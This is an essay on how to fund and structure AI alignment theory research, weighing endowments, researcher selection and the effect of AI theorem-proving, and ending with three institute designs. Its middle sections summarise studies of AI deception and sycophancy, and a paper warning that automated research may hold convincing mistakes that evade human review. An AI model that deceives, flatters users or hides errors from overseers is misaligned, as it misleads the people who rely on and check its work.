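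The time available also affects whether to build an endowment. At the Institute's average cost of $325,000 per person per year, $100 million pays for about 308 person-years of work. A funder could spend it all on 62 people for five years, or invest it and spend 4.5% a year to support 14 people permanently. In this example, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 79% if the funder spends the money and 29% if they invest it. The endowment would take 1/0.045, or about 22 years, to fund as many person-years.

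Spending quickly also has drawbacks. An institute that hires 62 people at once will probably hire weaker researchers than one that hires 14, and researchers with five years of funding will avoid problems that take ten. Still, anyone who expects superintelligence well within 22 years should be reluctant to lock money up. Sequent, which has since renamed itself Resolution, is planning around the next two or three years.

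Nobody knows how much time alignment researchers have, so a funder has to consider both short and long periods. A commenter on Kidd's post thought that researchers should put off work that would take a long time to become useful until they knew they had the time, for instance because governments had agreed to pause AI development. Kidd thought agent foundations would be especially useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress might stall for years. In the second, people might build AI systems that could do alignment research as well as human experts, halt further advances, and set those systems to work on aligning superintelligence. Existing theory would then help people judge the systems' research. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for the work but was still hesitant to bet on it.

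Kidd's argument is a good reason to keep some experts in training, because a funder can't create them in the month a pause begins. But it is a better argument for a modest group of them than for a large institute with lifetime posts.

The formula also treats time and people the same way. Extending the deadline from five years to ten raises the chance from 39% to 63%, as would doubling the staff to 40. Slowing AI down would also give everyone else's approach more time. Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that an additional person would do more good by slowing AI than by joining his field. He stays because theory is what he is best at, and he hopes others will deal with policy.

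### Whether curiosity leads to the needed problem

Flexner didn't need any particular discovery, but alignment researchers do. If only four of the 20 researchers happen to choose a problem that matters for alignment, the chance of a relevant breakthrough drops from 39% to 10% over five years, and from 95% to 45% over 30.

Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers already choose the wrong problems. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on something easier, produces small results, and keeps his motivation and funding. After enough cases like these, the field consists mostly of people like Bob, whether or not their work is useful.

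An institute that requires no deliverables could help Alice, since she wouldn't lose her funding after a few months without results. But Wentworth also describes a researcher who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier within seconds. Funding wouldn't change that, and freedom might make the hard part easier to avoid, because no one would ask why she had changed the subject.

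In his essay, Wentworth assumes that most of the field has gone wrong and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another liked the essay but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, if their taste was good enough. This reviewer preferred to see alignment as an attempt at deep scientific understanding rather than a single problem that everyone must face directly.

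The second reviewer may be right about people with excellent taste, but then the argument depends on finding them, which the field is bad at. An institute can encourage researchers to consider how their work bears on alignment without assigning them problems. The Institute's special years attract people who are already curious about a theme. An alignment institute could also ask each researcher to explain once a year how their work might matter for alignment, and let them continue if the answer is "I don't know yet". That would take them a day or two, and it might be enough for the researcher who turned back to notice what she had done.

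### What changes when AI proves theorems

In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems of the kind mathematicians had spent whole careers on. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists a complete computer-checkable version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that companies now run thousands of AI agents on a single problem and solve in hours problems that had been open for decades. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told a panel at MIT that mathematics had changed "more in the last two months than in the last 100 years".

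The Institute hosts one of the responses, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Institute professors Edward Witten and Camillo De Lellis. OpenAI had approached some of the mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, which takes no payment and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results. The group can't make a company do anything. But an institute that doesn't need an AI company's money is a good place for people who advise one, and an endowed alignment institute could offer the same independence.

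These results weaken one of the best arguments for long, unsupervised posts. Wiles needed years without visible progress because his proof took that long. If a machine can find such a proof in a day, fewer people will need such posts to search for one. The remaining argument is mostly that people may need years without publishing to find new questions and definitions, where it is harder to tell whether they are making progress.

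Mathematics may also come to share some of alignment theory's difficulties in choosing people. Mathematicians agreed about who was good largely because they could see who had proved what. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the advice of 32 mathematicians that departments should stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially where AI can produce one with little work. They want more credit for new questions, conjectures and clear explanations. These better measure what people can still add, but judging them depends more on taste.

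It is less clear whether AI can also choose the questions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five AI agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the scores. Twenty-eight human researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method.

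The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the failures that the researchers had ideas for. It took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favoured them, because they could revise their methods and the people couldn't. Their winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues also gave 30 groups of agents a researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, which is harder to explain away. For these tasks, human advice about where to begin had no measurable value.

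People had already done the most important part, though, by deciding what to measure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. An ordinary average would have ranked the first method higher, at 53%. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. So the agents did well after somebody had turned "deception" into several good measurements. Nobody has done this for "agency", and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

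AI models were much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues turned the researchers' clearest preferences into a test of 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did about as well as guessing.

The gap may not last. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions. The test also measures agreement with people, so a model that correctly disagreed with the researchers would score low.

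Models seem to do better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated, among other things, how central each critique's target was and how successfully the critique attacked it. Models that were more capable in general tended to come closer to the experts' ratings. That didn't happen in TASTE, where some of the most capable models were close to chance. An AI system may thus become a useful critic of conceptual work before it can be trusted to choose which projects to fund.

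Suppose researchers in the earlier example spend half of the 200 years per breakthrough choosing questions and half answering them. If AI made answering ten times faster, the average would fall to 110 years, and the chance that 20 researchers succeed within five years would rise from 39% to 60%. Choosing questions would take 100 of those 110 years, so even if AI answered every question instantly, the chance would rise only to 63%. Somebody who chose questions twice as well would therefore make a much bigger difference than before.

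Someone also has to judge the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research will contain convincing mistakes even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards a system for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. The results may also share hidden flaws. If three independent arguments for a system's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.1%. But if all three rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the risk is at least 5%, fifty times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people will eventually act rather like a funding body, assessing AI systems' research and deciding what gets resources.

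For now, AI that proves theorems makes people who are good at choosing questions and judging answers more valuable, and reduces the need for people who mainly supply proofs. That doesn't by itself justify giving the first group posts for life. The founders of Resolution think that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that the best researchers are still better than machines at this kind of judgment. But they also point out that anyone who believes in human-level AI has to believe that machines can acquire it. A researcher appointed for life at 35 could therefore hold the post for decades after it stopped being needed.

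AI may also reduce the time available for alignment research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that work on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities work by objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers rely on fallible human judgment and may not get a second attempt. If so, faster theorem-proving helps them less than it seems to, because more capable AI would also arrive sooner.

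### Three possible institutes

These premises support different institutes, depending on which of them a funder accepts.

| | A small endowed institute | Special years at an existing institute | A large group with experiments and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory progresses without outside checks | Needed, unless it arranges its own | Partly needed | Not needed |
| Peers can pick the right people | Essential | Helpful, but mistakes last a year | Essential for a few directors |
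| There are decades left | Needed | Not needed for the year itself, but probably for the results | Not needed |
| Curiosity finds the right problem | Needed | Organisers choose the theme | Directors choose the areas |

The small institute would most resemble the one in Princeton. With 12 researchers, at the Institute's average cost per researcher, it would need an endowment of about $87 million. To rely less on peer selection, it could appoint people for seven years instead of for life, and let three or four respected researchers with different views each fill a few places. It could also pay outside critics to attack its definitions and look for predictions that experimenters could test. It makes most sense for a funder who thinks that superintelligence is probably more than 20 years away, or that governments will pause its development.

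A special year needs much less confidence. An existing institute could invite about 30 mathematicians, philosophers and machine learning researchers to work on a single question, such as what it means for a system to have a goal. They could spend the first term in three groups, each writing its own definition. In the second term they could check whether the definitions agree and work out what they imply about a real model. At the Institute's average cost, this would take about $10 million. The visitors would need secure jobs to go back to, which many young alignment researchers don't have, so the organisers might have to fund a second year for some of them.

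Resolution is already building the third kind. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will get $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. A handful of research directors will have a lot of freedom to decide what their teams work on and whom they hire. They report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The teams will combine proofs with experiments, so that one can catch errors the other misses, and will use AI agents heavily for both.

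This plan needs directors with good judgment and AI agents that become reliable enough in time, but it doesn't need decades or undirected curiosity. Resolution's founders say they aren't confident that the agents will be ready. They also don't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and they admit that recruiting so many experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for beginners. The Institute's temporary memberships were designed for people early in their careers, so somebody else would have to provide that part of the model.
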